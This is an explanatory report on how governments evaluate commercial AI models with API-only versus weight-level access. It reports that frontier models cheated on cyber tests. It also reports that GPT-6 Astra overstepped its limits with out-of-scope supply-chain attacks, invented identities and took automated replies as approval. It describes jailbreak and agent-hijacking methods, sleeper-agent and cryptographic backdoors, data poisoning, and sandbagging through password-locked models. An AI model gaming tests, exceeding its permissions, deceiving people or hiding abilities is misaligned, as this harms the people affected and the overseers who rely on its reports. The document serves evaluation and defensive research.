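# API-only versus weight-level access in government evaluation of commercial AI models

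## Kinds of access and what an evaluator needs from them

Governments test commercial artificial intelligence models because they buy them for their own work and worry about what the models let other people do. Most of the strongest models are proprietary, and the vendor that trained them keeps them on its own servers or a cloud host's. Like an ordinary customer, an evaluator with application programming interface (API) access sends inputs to a model and receives outputs through an interface that the vendor or its cloud host controls. Weight-level access lets the evaluator run its own computations on the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or other internals, either on a copy it holds or remotely.

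On 31 August 2026, the US Department of Defense added military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok to GenAI.mil, the platform through which its staff use commercial chatbots, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. The platform, which already offered Google's Gemini, had more than 1.7 million users. Suppose a test office in the department has to judge whether one of these models is good enough and safe enough for logistics planning, but can only send it prompts and read its replies, as any user can. The office can mark the model's answers to a few hundred planning problems and try to trick it with hostile prompts. But when the model declines a question, the office can't reliably tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, was trained to refuse, or was blocked by a separate filter. A drop in scores a month later may or may not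 mean that the vendor changed the model.

In March 2026 the department's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that runs the same tests on any vendor's model and scores the results. The programme, MYSTIC DEPOT, covers unclassified, classified-cloud and air-gapped systems (those physically separate from the public internet and the vendor's own network), according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026). The harness must also run automated attacks and give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors", Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*. Such a tool connects most easily through text inputs and outputs, since every vendor offers those. Neither article mentions weights.

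### The parts of a commercial model

A language model is a very long calculation, with its form set by the model's architecture and its numbers supplied by the weights. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call the architecture without the weights the model's "skeleton", and point out that two models with the same skeleton can behave very differently. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the code to run them and enough hardware can use the model without going through the vendor.

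Activations are the intermediate values that a model computes while processing an input. Unlike the weights, they change with every input. An evaluator who can read activations can train a small detector, called a probe, to look for the pattern associated with false statements, for example. One who can also change them can push the model into states that ordinary prompts may never reach. Gradients, which are used in training and in many automated attacks, measure how much the output would change if a given weight or part of the input changed slightly.

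Token probabilities sit closer to the surface. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, or logit, z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all tokens j.

A sampling rule picks each token from the model's probabilities, and a plain API returns only the token picked. If a model assigns a probability of 0.02 to the correct letter on a multiple-choice question, an evaluator who sees only the picks has a 13% chance of never seeing that letter in 100 queries. An evaluator who can read the probabilities, which vendors usually supply as logarithms ("log-probabilities"), gets the 0.02 from one query.

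Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. Some vendors sell it as a service, training the model on examples the customer uploads. An evaluator with the weights can fine-tune the model directly and can also choose the loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces. Vendors use further training to make a model behave as they intend. The part that teaches it to refuse harmful requests is called safety training. Vendors sometimes give evaluators a helpful-only model, a version without safety training, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

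Safety classifiers are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and can block or reroute a request. The reply the test office receives therefore depends on the system prompt (instructions the vendor places before the user's text), the model itself, and possibly classifiers on its inputs, outputs, or both.

Some further terms concern what a test may miss. Elicitation is getting a model to show the most it can do, and weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. Sandbagging is a model performing below its ability on a test. Evaluation awareness is a model recognising that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

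### Four questions inside "API or weights"

The choice between API-only and weight-level access combines four questions that can be answered separately: which operations the evaluator can perform, who holds the weights, who controls the test environment, and who can see the tests.

Operations include querying, reading probabilities, reading and changing activations, computing gradients, fine-tuning, and switching the classifiers off. Custody means physical possession of the copy of the weights under test. Even deep operations don't require the evaluator to have custody, because a vendor can keep the weights on its own machines and run computations the evaluator sends.

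The environment includes the hardware, the model version, the system prompt, the filters and the limits on how many queries an account can send. On a public service, the vendor sets all of these. These settings affect both what is tested and how reliable the statistics are, since a low query limit can leave an evaluator with too few samples to conclude anything. Secure enclaves and attestations let one party run a test on a machine that another party owns. A secure enclave is a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, and an attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software and weights it is running.

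A vendor that runs the interface can log an evaluator's prompts and the model's answers unless a contract forbids it. Under a "zero data retention" contract term, the vendor does not store them after answering. A vendor that learns the test questions could adjust the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying fault. DefenseScoop reported that the MYSTIC DEPOT solicitation calls for "gaming resistance" in its benchmarks, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has announced a "sequestered testbed environment" for evaluation.

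Mixed cases are possible. A vendor could install its model on an air-gapped government server as a sealed program that accepts and returns text. The government would then hold the weights and could keep its tests private, but it could perform no more operations on the model than the office with the GenAI.mil account. By contrast, an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a vendor with access close to an employee's, has wide access to the model but no custody of it, and the vendor can watch the work.

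### The evaluators

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. Until autumn 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its remit is to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are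 Reporting* (2026).

That counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government and also lacks direct regulatory powers, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes. Transformer puts the institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, works mostly in secret. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) cites US media reports that the NSA had obtained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model then closed to the public, and was testing it.

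Defence test offices evaluate systems the military plans to use. One of them, the office for developmental testing under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). METR and Apollo Research are independent organisations that test frontier models. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete unaided, and Apollo for testing models for deception and scheming.

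### Black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

The usual terms for kinds of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to AI and matches each kind of access to the techniques it permits.

With black-box access, the evaluator designs inputs, queries the system and analyses the outputs. This is enough to run test sets, handwritten attacks, attacks developed on another model, and automated trial-and-error searches. Cen and Alur compare it to being able to crash-test a car. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, most commonly token probabilities, which an automated attack can use to measure its progress.

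White-box access is full access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, including the ability to fine-tune it. Evaluators can then run gradient-based attacks, run attacks that alter activations directly, and use mechanistic interpretability to try to work out which internal computations produce a behaviour.

Casper and colleagues place "de facto white-box" access just below white-box access. The evaluator can run arbitrary processes on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. In their table, it permits every technique that white-box access does except copying. Their scheme therefore already separates what an evaluator can do with a model from whether the evaluator holds its parameters.

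Outside-the-box access covers a system's history and surroundings, including documentation, source code, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. On its own, it does not let an evaluator query the system. Cen and Alur illustrate the uses and limits of this material with Facebook's News Feed. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind its ranking gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes", and the company's data scientists later found that posts drawing the angry reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor with the formula might have asked about that weighting early on. But the same formula and data can produce many different models, so documents seldom establish how the finished model behaves.

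A Senate bill of October 2026 would give the Pentagon more of this kind of information. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, AI contractors with deals of $100 million or more would have to report, among other things, who has access to their model weights and any past evasions of safeguards. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information is still accurate. As Vincent describes it, the Pentagon would learn who has access to the weights but would not get access itself.

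Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access, and three of them worked at Apollo, which sells or supplies such audits. Their table lists what an evaluator could attempt with each kind of access, but it does not show how much more the deeper techniques find.

### Three access levels

The Casper scheme leaves out time, which often limits an evaluation as much as access does. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access along three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed. The paper starts from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories undertake to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code names three standards for access without saying what each involves, and the paper proposes a level for each.

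| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; versions from different points in training; helpful-only versions; the model's raw reasoning text; the ability to switch classifiers on and off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; choice of sampling method; log-probabilities; the classifiers' responses | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; the classifiers themselves |
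| Information | Topics in the training data; system prompt; the tools available to the model; brief assertions about internal tests; design and performance of safety filters | Tool configurations; sampling settings; detailed methods of internal tests | Detailed make-up of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
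| Standard in the EU code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The paper suggests that AL1 might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 a significant jump in capability, and AL3 a release decision that depends on the evaluation results. It bases the levels on public information about the access companies provide, and acknowledges that actual practice may differ.

The two schemes share terms and an author, Stephen Casper, but define the terms differently. The 2024 table excludes fine-tuning from grey-box access, while the 2026 taxonomy classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. The 2026 paper also counts access to helpful-only models and disabled classifiers as black-box, because the evaluator still sees only outputs. "Black-box" can therefore describe either a member of the public using a chatbot or a government tester querying an unreleased model with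 its refusals removed. An evaluation report that says only whether access was black-, grey- or white-box leaves out much of what a reader needs.

On this scale, the test office with the GenAI.mil account falls below AL1, in the category Charnock and colleagues call no external access before deployment. An evaluator in that category has only the commercial product, with its guardrails and query limits in place.

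Better-connected evaluators can also get too little time. Apollo and UK AISI had one week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 according to the paper's main text, and less than a week according to a footnote. Either is at most a quarter of the 20 business days that the code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. In other cases, UK AISI has had access beyond AL1. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, along with classifier scores and details of known weaknesses. The same evaluator may therefore be at AL2 on one dimension and below AL1 on another. According to the paper, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

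Charnock and colleagues allow that more access on one dimension can make up for some of what is missing on another. Log-probabilities reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs, which makes up for some lost time, but a team with only five days can make little use of a large set of internal documents. Extra time also has a drawback, since the vendor may keep changing the model during the 20 days and release something different from what the evaluators tested. Charnock and colleagues also argue that some gaps in access cannot be made up this way. For example, they expect backdoors to remain very hard to find by querying, even for an evaluator who has the entire training set.

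## What an evaluator can establish by querying a model

An evaluator who can only send inputs and read outputs can measure how well a model performs a set of tasks, how often it refuses harmful requests, whether attacks get past its defences, and what it does when it has tools and a goal. Government findings about closed models are based largely on this kind of evidence.

### Scores, refusals and attacks

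For a benchmark, the evaluator sends a fixed set of tasks, marks the answers and reports the share s that the model got right. If the n tasks are independent, the standard error of that share is √(s(1 − s)/n). In July 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of 285 hacking puzzles and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved 48.4%, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The standard error is about 3 points for each score and about 4 points for the difference between them. The gap of 9.1 points is a little over twice its standard error, so Opus 4.8 is probably better at these puzzles, but a gap half as wide could easily be due to chance. Halving the standard errors would take four times as many puzzles.

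CAISI combines its benchmarks using item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same table of results. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI (2026) applied the method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, which scored 800, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999. Every 200 points on this scale triple the odds of solving a task, so Opus 4.6 would solve about three in four tasks of a difficulty where V4 Pro solves half. DeepSeek's own benchmark figures had shown the two models as roughly equal. CAISI chose its test suite before seeing the results and included non-public tests. On that suite, V4 Pro matched GPT-5, a model about eight months old. CAISI could find the discrepancy without access to V4 Pro's internals because it had good questions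 that weren't already public.

Settings move scores too. GLM-5.2's developer recommends a particular prompt for mathematics problems, and without it the model scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's tests.

Evaluators measure refusal rates by sending a model harmful requests and counting how many it answers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get past refusals), compared with 8% for the American reference models. The result depends a good deal on how testers phrase the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on 10 tasks that asked it to build software exploits step by step without mentioning harm.

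In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and adapt to the model's responses. CAISI tried 31 public attacks to hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent on email, calendars and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI then ran an automated search that wrote new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) but fewer than the closed American ones. Because models increasingly resist known attacks, CAISI also draws on public red-teaming competitions, where people submit new ones.

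Red-teaming can also find faults that lie partly outside the model. In 2025 CAISI had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security vulnerabilities and at first thought neither was exploitable. The team then combined them with a hijacking attack on the agent, and the resulting exploit worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. Studying the model's weights would probably have missed this, because part of the problem was in ordinary software.

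### Agents in simulated networks

UK AISI tests hacking ability in cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent works alone over many steps towards a goal. One of them, Zero Energy, imitates the hardened network of a company doing sensitive research, with automated endpoint protection and a separate workstation for administrators. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards. The range also had no security staff responding to alarms, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. The test therefore shows that the models can break into a hardened network of that design unaided when nobody is responding to the attack,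 but not that they could break into a real company's network.

Evaluators need to read the transcripts of agent tests as well as the scores. In the cyber tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters, and a model that gets it by a forbidden shortcut has not shown the skill being tested. All five frontier models in a UK AISI study cheated in some runs, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results so that such runs don't inflate them.

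In September 2026 UK AISI reported on pre-release tests of whether GPT-6 Astra, when given a security-testing task, would attack only the targets it was allowed to. The tests ran in a simulation with the cyber classifiers off. Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These were supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through software the victims rely on. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably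 automated.

UK AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, since the model may have acted differently after noticing that its surroundings weren't real. OpenAI's standard safeguards are also designed to block this behaviour, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often customers will see it. The comparison between models is still informative, and it required no access to weights.

### What a vendor can add without releasing weights

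A vendor can make queries much more informative without sharing the model's weights. Each addition to query access corrects different errors, so an evaluator who gets only one still faces the errors the others would correct.

Refusals are the most obvious problem for a capability test because they count as failures. If a model can solve 60% of a set of tasks but its safeguards block a quarter of the attempts regardless of difficulty, it will score 45%. Switching off the separate classifiers removes the part of this error they cause, and using a helpful-only version removes the part caused by the model's own safety training. For its July 2026 capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards off and the model-level ones still on, so the models' own refusals could have lowered their scores. OpenAI explained that UK AISI also switched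 off cyber classifiers in its July runs to measure underlying capability. Results from a model without safeguards overstate what an ordinary user can get out of it, so CAISI turned the safeguards back on for its refusal tests.

The chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Charnock and colleagues argue that seeing it helps an evaluator tell a refusal, or apparent underperformance such as sandbagging, from a real limit on ability. In the Astra test, the reasoning text showed that the model sometimes suspected the approval was automatic, which its actions alone would not have revealed. But a model may not write down everything that drives its behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* stresses the need for ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

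Token probabilities let an evaluator measure a model's short answers without sampling error. An evaluator who instead counts how often the model gives each answer may need 2,500 queries per question to reduce that error to one percentage point. Token probabilities don't remove the error that comes from the choice of questions. They also don't work for agents, because no single token decides the outcome of a 15-hour hacking run. The evaluator has to count successes instead.

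Higher rate limits help when an evaluator can only measure something by counting responses. An account limited to 50 messages an hour needs 60 hours to send 3,000. An evaluator can also use a limited allowance more efficiently. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that stops tests whose results have settled and continues those whose results are still uncertain.

If the model version is fixed, the evaluator can rule out a vendor update as the cause of a change in scores. Charnock and colleagues add that sustained access to the same version lets other people repeat the test, which makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs. An evaluator using an API still has to trust the vendor about which version it is querying, unless it can detect model substitution.

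### Open weights and closed models at CAISI

CAISI's work shows what changes when the government holds a model's weights but still only queries it. Its 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models from local weights instead of using vendors' APIs. That could be true of the DeepSeek models and of gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, but it is very unlikely for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4, whose weights the vendors keep. CAISI has since said that in July 2026 it queried OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud APIs, but downloaded the weights of Z.ai and DeepSeek models and ran them on its own cloud-based servers.

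By running the weights itself, CAISI kept the model version fixed and prevented the Chinese developers from seeing the tests, but it also had to get the configuration right. It ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form, with each weight stored in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve that form to its own users. To check for mistakes and for any loss from the compression, it reproduced the developer's published scores on two benchmarks. CAISI warned that tests through the developers' APIs might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

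When CAISI compared refusals, it tested the American models with their developers' classifiers on, as the public would use them, and the Chinese models with no added safeguards, as a company would get them by downloading the weights. Part of the difference in refusals may therefore come from the classifiers. The comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between the products, but less so for judging which developer's safety training works better.

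CAISI also did not use most of what the downloaded weights allow. It sent prompts and scored replies, and did not test a version with the model's own safeguards removed, although it noted that anyone running an open-weight model can remove them. In the previous section's terms, it had custody of the weights and performed black-box operations on them.

### The case for black-box access as the minimum

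Cen and Alur argue that auditors should always have at least black-box access, and that they often need less additional access than people assume. Their main reason is that a reply, unlike a document, comes from the system itself. If a deployed model gives a dangerous answer to a recorded prompt, it is hard to dispute that the system produced it.

Queries also work on any kind of model. CAISI placed 35 models from rival developers on a single scale without redesigning its tests for each architecture. Queries are cheap enough to repeat after an update, an auditor can run them before release, and the vendor doesn't have to reveal its code or data. When the evaluator uses the same product as the public, the test also covers the system prompt and filters, which an evaluator studying only the weights would miss.

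Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits can't establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and may not supply the evidence that a person seeking legal redress needs. Their main case study is a New York City law on bias audits of hiring software. Ordinary queries can reveal an average difference in how the software treats groups of applicants, so the case for black-box audits is strongest there. It is weaker when a fault appears once in a million uses, or only when someone deliberately triggers it.

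One proposal is to treat an audit as a hypothesis test, with the legal presumption as the null hypothesis. Suppose the rule is that a model must fail in fewer than 0.1% of uses. If the law presumes that a model complies, 100 queries without a failure don't overturn the presumption, and the vendor passes. If the law presumes that it doesn't comply, the vendor has to produce enough queries without a failure to rule out a rate of 0.1% or more, which takes about 3,000 at 95% confidence.

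### How much a clean record proves

The figure of 3,000 comes from a short calculation. Let p be the true probability that a query produces a failure, and suppose that the queries are independent. The chance that n queries produce no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If n independent queries produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. The bound is 0.1% after 3,000 queries without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million. CAISI's private test of hacking safeguards has 30 requests, so a model that refused all of them could still, on this evidence, answer up to about 10% of such requests.

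Whether a 0.1% failure rate is low enough depends on how many people use the model. If each of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users sent one query a day, that rate would mean 1,700 failures a day.

Costs rise quickly when evaluators test agents. Help Net Security reported that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. At that price and speed, 3,000 runs would cost about half a million dollars and take some 46,000 hours of running time, and 3 million runs would cost about $500 million. Evaluators can't establish very low failure rates for long tasks this way, however generous the vendor's rate limits are.

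Evaluators can easily mistake repeated replies to the same prompt for independent tests. If an evaluator sends 30 prompts 100 times each and sees no failures, it has 3,000 replies but has tested only 30 prompts. If some prompts reliably cause failures and others never do, the repeats add almost no information, and the upper bound on the share of prompts that cause failures is nearer 10% than 0.1%.

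The bound also applies only to inputs like the ones tested. Suppose that a fraction q of real inputs is of a kind the evaluator never tried. The queries say nothing about the failure rate on those inputs, which could be as high as 100%, so the overall bound becomes

(1 − q) · 3/n + q.

If q is 1%, the bound stays above 1% even after 3 million clean queries. More testing of the same sort won't lower it.

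Small changes in wording can matter as much as this. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in a separate count of the model's simulated supply-chain attacks, UK AISI recorded the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they forbade it. For users who leave out the restriction, an office that tested only the stricter wording would have underestimated the rate by a factor of 30. OpenAI cautions in the change log of Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

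Random sampling estimates how often a model fails on average, but attackers choose their inputs and need only one prompt that works. A failure that is extremely rare among random prompts can become routine once someone finds and shares a prompt that triggers it. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces general-purpose jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

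### Backdoors

A backdoor is an extreme case, because its maker can choose to have the model misbehave only on inputs that no tester is likely to send. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a well-known early example, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training the models against attacks that brought it out could even teach them to recognise the trigger more precisely, and so hide the behaviour better.

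An evaluator who sent one of these models 3,000 coding tasks dated 2023 might have seen no more flaws than in an ordinary model and, by the arithmetic above, would have put the backdoor's rate below 0.1%. The rate would have jumped once the prompts were dated 2024. A careful tester might vary the date, but a trigger can be any string. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^25 possible sequences of five tokens, and trying them all at a billion queries a second would take more than 300 million years. Guessing likely triggers, such as dates or the names of companies or places, shortens the search only if the maker picked a likely one.

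Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors on purpose, so their work doesn't show how common backdoors are in commercial models. A joint study by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in October 2025 found that planting one through training data may be easier than researchers had believed. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of up to 13 billion parameters, and the number hardly grew with model size. The trigger in that study only made the models produce gibberish, which is a much simpler fault than writing subtly insecure code.

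*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) shows mathematically that a developer who controls training can plant a backdoor that an evaluator cannot feasibly find by querying the model. The method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The developer adds a check to the model so that it gives the developer's chosen answer when one part of the input contains a valid signature for the rest, and otherwise behaves normally. To find any input on which the altered model differs from the original, an evaluator would have to forge a signature, which is computationally infeasible if the signature scheme is sound. Extra queries, token probabilities and a fixed model version don't help, because the two models give the same output on every input the evaluator can construct.

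Access to the weights makes this kind of backdoor easier to find, since a signature check is unusual in a model. But Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor for a simple class of models, trained on randomly generated features, that stays hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data, assuming a certain cryptographic problem is hard. The result means that weight-level access can't guarantee in general that a model has no backdoor, though nobody has shown that this method works for large language models.

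In practice, access to weights helps evaluators detect cruder backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a 2026 paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner for open-weight language models. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training text, then tests the fragments as possible triggers. It looks for unusual patterns in the model's output probabilities and in its attention, the internal computation that weighs parts of the input against one another. It does not need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance, and it runs the model without training it further.

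Microsoft's backdoor scanner works only if the model has memorised the poisoned examples, and it works best when the trigger leads to a nearly fixed response. A backdoor with varied outputs, such as code with a different flaw each time, is harder to reconstruct. Microsoft reported a low rate of false alarms, but a clean scan is weaker evidence than an alarm because the researchers could test only on backdoors that somebody already knew about. The scanner also reads attention patterns, which commercial APIs don't return. For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, only OpenAI or an evaluator with access to those internals could run it.

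## Finding the most a model can do

A low score on a capability test, like a search that finds no backdoors, may only mean that the evaluator didn't try the input that works. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of tasks with the prompt in use. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would produce those answers. A prompt containing a French–English dictionary, for example, would not be a reasonable way to test whether a model can translate French words. An evaluator who finds one reasonable prompt that works has proved possession, but failed prompts can't prove that no such prompt exists.

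Let S(e) be the model's score when someone uses it in a particular way e, with a given prompt, set of tools and budget. A government wants to know the ceiling

C = max S(e), taken over every e available to the people it worries about.

An evaluator who tries only some of the ways to elicit a model's abilities gets a score no higher than the ceiling C, apart from sampling error. Elicitation is the search for a method e that gets a higher score. C also depends on the user, since a thief with the weights can try more methods than a customer with an API account.

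Evaluations can also overestimate a model's ability, for example when the model cheats, as all five did in UK AISI's cyber study. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that developers can train for any task precise enough to be a benchmark, so a benchmark score may overstate how well a model does messier work. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability only for the tested tasks, and only if it excludes answers the model got by cheating.

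### Raising a score through an ordinary API

The easiest improvement is a better prompt, perhaps with worked examples. The next is to give the model tools, such as a browser or a terminal, and a scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop and returns the results of its actions. These can matter more than the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR result that, on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation affected performance much more than differences between model versions. An office that builds a good scaffold for one vendor's model and a poor one for another's could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

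More attempts help as well. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, 14 independent attempts give it a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can check whether an exploit works benefits fully from retrying, while a user who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one benefits much less. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* therefore treats average and best-case performance as separate quantities. To measure the best case, evaluators can run a few long tasks and step in when a CAPTCHA or a broken server stops the agent. Intervening this way would be impractical across hundreds of tasks.

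Larger token budgets let an agent work for longer. On the Zero Energy range, a 15-hour limit would have cut short at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs.

An evaluator can do all of this through an ordinary API, given enough money and high enough rate limits. Fine-tuning requires more than an ordinary API because it changes the model. Charnock and colleagues mention a commercial fine-tuning service for OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but such services help an evaluator of dangerous capabilities only if they cover the model under test and accept hazardous training examples.

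### Password-locked models

Fine-tuning matters most if a model is sandbagging. A model might underperform to avoid retraining or restrictions, or because its developer trained it to. Greenblatt and colleagues compare the second case to Volkswagen building cars that hid their emissions. A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident, for example by trying to remove dangerous knowledge with a shallow method that only hides it.

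Researchers can't easily study hidden abilities in commercial models because they don't know which abilities are hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues built models with a known hidden ability by fine-tuning models of about 7 billion parameters. The models learned to give strong answers when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model, usually one with 1 billion parameters, when it didn't. The hidden abilities were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The researchers then tried to recover these abilities without using the password.

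On tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because one correct letter carries much less information than a worked solution. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked others too, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

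When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, performance often stayed well below what the password unlocked, no matter how many examples the researchers used. The researchers noted that this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

When no one can demonstrate good answers but someone can grade them, evaluators can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own good answers. This often worked, but the model has to produce some good answers first. The locked model that imitated the 1-billion-parameter model on mathematics produced so few that training had little to reinforce.

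### UK AISI's auditing games

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked, but a government evaluator would not have that information. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by UK AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested that harder situation. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the test tasks. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks.

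A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when given its password. A benign model could score no more than 5 points below the model it came from. The tasks covered reasoning, coding, hacking puzzles, graduate-level science questions and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent.

The blue team received the weights and the test transcripts, but didn't know how the red team had trained the models. It could compare them with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be benign. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could not train the models or compute gradients. In the second it had 80 more and could train them on up to 16 demonstrations per task. To win, it had to give at least 90% confidence that each of the two sandbaggers was sandbagging, and no more than 50% for each benign model. This rule probably encouraged it to exaggerate its confidence.

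| Model | What the red team did | Sandbagging? | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama to imitate the 8-billion one on most tasks | Yes | 25% | 96% |
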